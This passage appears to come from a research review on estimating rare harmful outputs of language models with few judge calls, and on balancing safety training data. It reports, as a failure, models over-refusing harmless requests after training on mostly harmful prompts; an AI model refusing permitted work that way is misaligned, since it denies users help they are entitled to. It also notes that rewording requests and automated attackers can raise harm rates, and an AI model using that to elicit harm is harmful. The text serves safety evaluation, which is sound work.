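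Suppose the model in training gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time and the proposal gives the same ones 10% of the time. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.01. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about 50 are harmful, so the estimated rate of harmful responses for the model is 50 × 0.01/500 = 0.1%. If the trainer instead drew 500 responses from the model itself, it would have a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones.

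Angell and colleagues create the proposal model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless examples. To keep the proposal close to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after a few tokens. They choose these settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

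The method needs access to the model's parameters, which a trainer has. A worse problem is that the proposal can miss a kind of harm that the original model produces, in which case the estimate is still correct on average but too low in most runs. Angell and colleagues used the importance weights to measure harm, not to train. In a training update, the same weights would keep the expected gradient unchanged, so sampling more harmful responses would reduce the gradient's noise without giving those responses too much influence.

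They also found that rewording a request can change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated rate for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A trainer who finds a request safe in thousands of samples therefore knows little about its paraphrases, which is another reason to spread calls over many prompts.

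Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second model. They start many responses, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy responses in sparse bins and drop some from crowded ones, always leaving at least one in each. Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished responses look risky and each response has a weight of 0.01. The method might replace those 4 with 50 copies that split their total weight of 0.04, so each copy has a weight of 0.0008. If ten of the copies turn out harmful and no other response does, the estimated rate is 0.8%. The estimate is unbiased even if the bins predict harm badly.

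In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 responses from a Llama model and came closer to the reference rates than Angell and colleagues' method in all three categories of harm. On requests about illegal goods, they estimated 0.31% and the other method 0.57%, against a reference rate of 0.25% from 10,000 direct samples. But this was a weak test of the other method, because its proposal is meant to produce harm more often than the unmodified model, and on disinformation it produced harm in only 2.3% of responses, compared with the unmodified model's 2.6%. In that category, Liu and colleagues' estimates varied between runs by about half a percentage point, as estimates from 1,024 direct samples would. These techniques seem worthwhile only for rates well below 1%.

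Liu and colleagues' method does have an advantage when developers widen their definition of harm. In a test on toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old responses. The better versions of their method stayed within about 2% of the true rate, while Angell and colleagues' method gave estimates that were 58% too low. However, late in each response, Liu and colleagues' method has to score every unfinished response at each pause, which could cancel any saving if the judge is expensive.

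### Estimating and forecasting even rarer outputs

Harm can also come from rare prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random input makes a small language model pick a particular next token. The true probabilities, checked with about four billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method had only 65,536 model calls, so direct sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

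Importance sampling over inputs gave the best estimates. The alternative, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extends it to events outside the sample. It was less accurate but better than direct sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour. That interests Wu and Hilton because training a model to lower its estimated harm probability could then work even where a search for harmful inputs fails.

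Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while the best extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Their alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Their method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the older extrapolation method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

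When dividing judge calls, underestimating harm is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate leads the trainer to stop checking a dangerous class, while an overestimate only uses some extra calls. But these experiments used single tokens and models with one to four layers, so it's unclear how well the methods would estimate harm in full responses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict harm in a large deployment from a small evaluation. If query i has probability $p_i$ of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful response across n queries is

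$$1-\prod_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)$$

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of seeing at least one is 63%. A few queries often cause much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation, transform them so that they should lie on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to forecast the risk for more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings in that experiment, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

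The forecasts were also tested as a way to allocate a budget. An automated attacker searching for the query most likely to cause harm had to choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A similar forecast could help choose which class of prompts to search, but these gains are modest, and the experiment allocated a budget for generating queries rather than for judge calls.

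### Screening with a cheap classifier

A trainer can also run a cheap classifier on every response and send only the flagged ones to the expensive judge. Suppose 0.2% of responses are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 998 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged responses are harmful, but the judge checks 1,178 responses instead of 100,000.

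A more sensitive screen quickly becomes inefficient. If the classifier caught 99% of harmful responses but flagged 10% of harmless ones, the judge would have to check 9,000 more responses to find 18 more harmful ones. Each additional harmful response would take 500 calls to find, the same as judging responses at random.

The 20 harmful responses that the first screen misses are about one in 5,000 of the unflagged responses, so a 95% chance of finding even one takes nearly 15,000 calls, 12 times as many as judging every flagged response. A spot check of 1,000 unflagged responses would probably find none, and that result would still be consistent with nearly 300 missed harmful responses, more than the screen catches.

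These misses matter more in training than in a one-off measurement. If the classifier never recognises some kind of harm, the trainer never penalises it, and the model may produce it more often. The trainer should therefore keep judging a random sample of unflagged responses throughout training, sampling more heavily from the classes where a miss would do the most damage.

To measure the overall harm rate, the trainer can treat flagged and unflagged responses as two classes. Neyman allocation assigns 23% of the calls to the flagged responses and reduces the variance by 83% compared with random sampling. With 2,000 calls, the standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.04 percentage points. The estimate includes harms that the classifier misses, so the classifier does not bias it.

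### Training on more harmful prompts

Oversampling dangerous requests finds more harm, but it has the well-documented side effect of making the model refuse harmless ones. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model online with GRPO, using 2,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt, and varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model more resistant to attacks but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

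When the model was trained only on harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising and the model resorted to short refusals. Adding harmless prompts that looked dangerous reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe. A class of sensitive prompts should therefore include these borderline cases and guarantee them a minimum share of the annotation budget.

More safety training also brings diminishing returns. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that safety levelled off early in GRPO training on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Over-refusal got worse, which the paper attributes to using the same limit on drift from the starting model for both kinds of prompt.

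Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, shows the same trade-off. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on Arabic prompts. When they used only refusals as examples, all five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 30 steps. The best share of refusals varied by model. With 5% refusals, one model refused 92% of harmful prompts and 18% of harmless ones. Another refused only 79% of harmful prompts at that share and needed 20% refusals to reach 90%.

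The balance between kinds of example seems to matter more than the number of harmful ones:

- In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to make models refuse, but the share of harmless prompts that one model answered was 44%, compared with 81% after training on a full set of 959 examples.
- The developers of *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. Over-refusal nearly doubled, and restoring the original proportion of general data fixed most of it.
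- *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal.
- *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that about 13,000 well-chosen safety examples could replace 60,000.
- *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites earlier work in which up to 5% safety data was enough to preserve a model's safety during later training, while larger shares could cause exaggerated refusals.

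These studies mostly measure common failures. Kim and colleagues tested attacks based on 400 harmful requests, but even if none of 400 responses were harmful, the true harm rate could still be 0.75%. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of harm. Human annotators checked 44 responses in which Zbib and colleagues' models had not effectively refused a harmful prompt, and found that 25 were harmful.

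No study discussed here changes how judge calls are divided and then measures rare harms in the trained model. Kim and colleagues come closest. They vary the share of harmful prompts, which changes how much judging goes to those prompts but also changes the prompts used for training. To detect a drop in the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% with 80% probability, researchers would have to judge about 23,500 responses from each of the two models being compared, and more if the rate varied between training runs. If importance sampling reduced this number as much as Angell and colleagues report, 1,200 to 2,400 responses per model might be enough.
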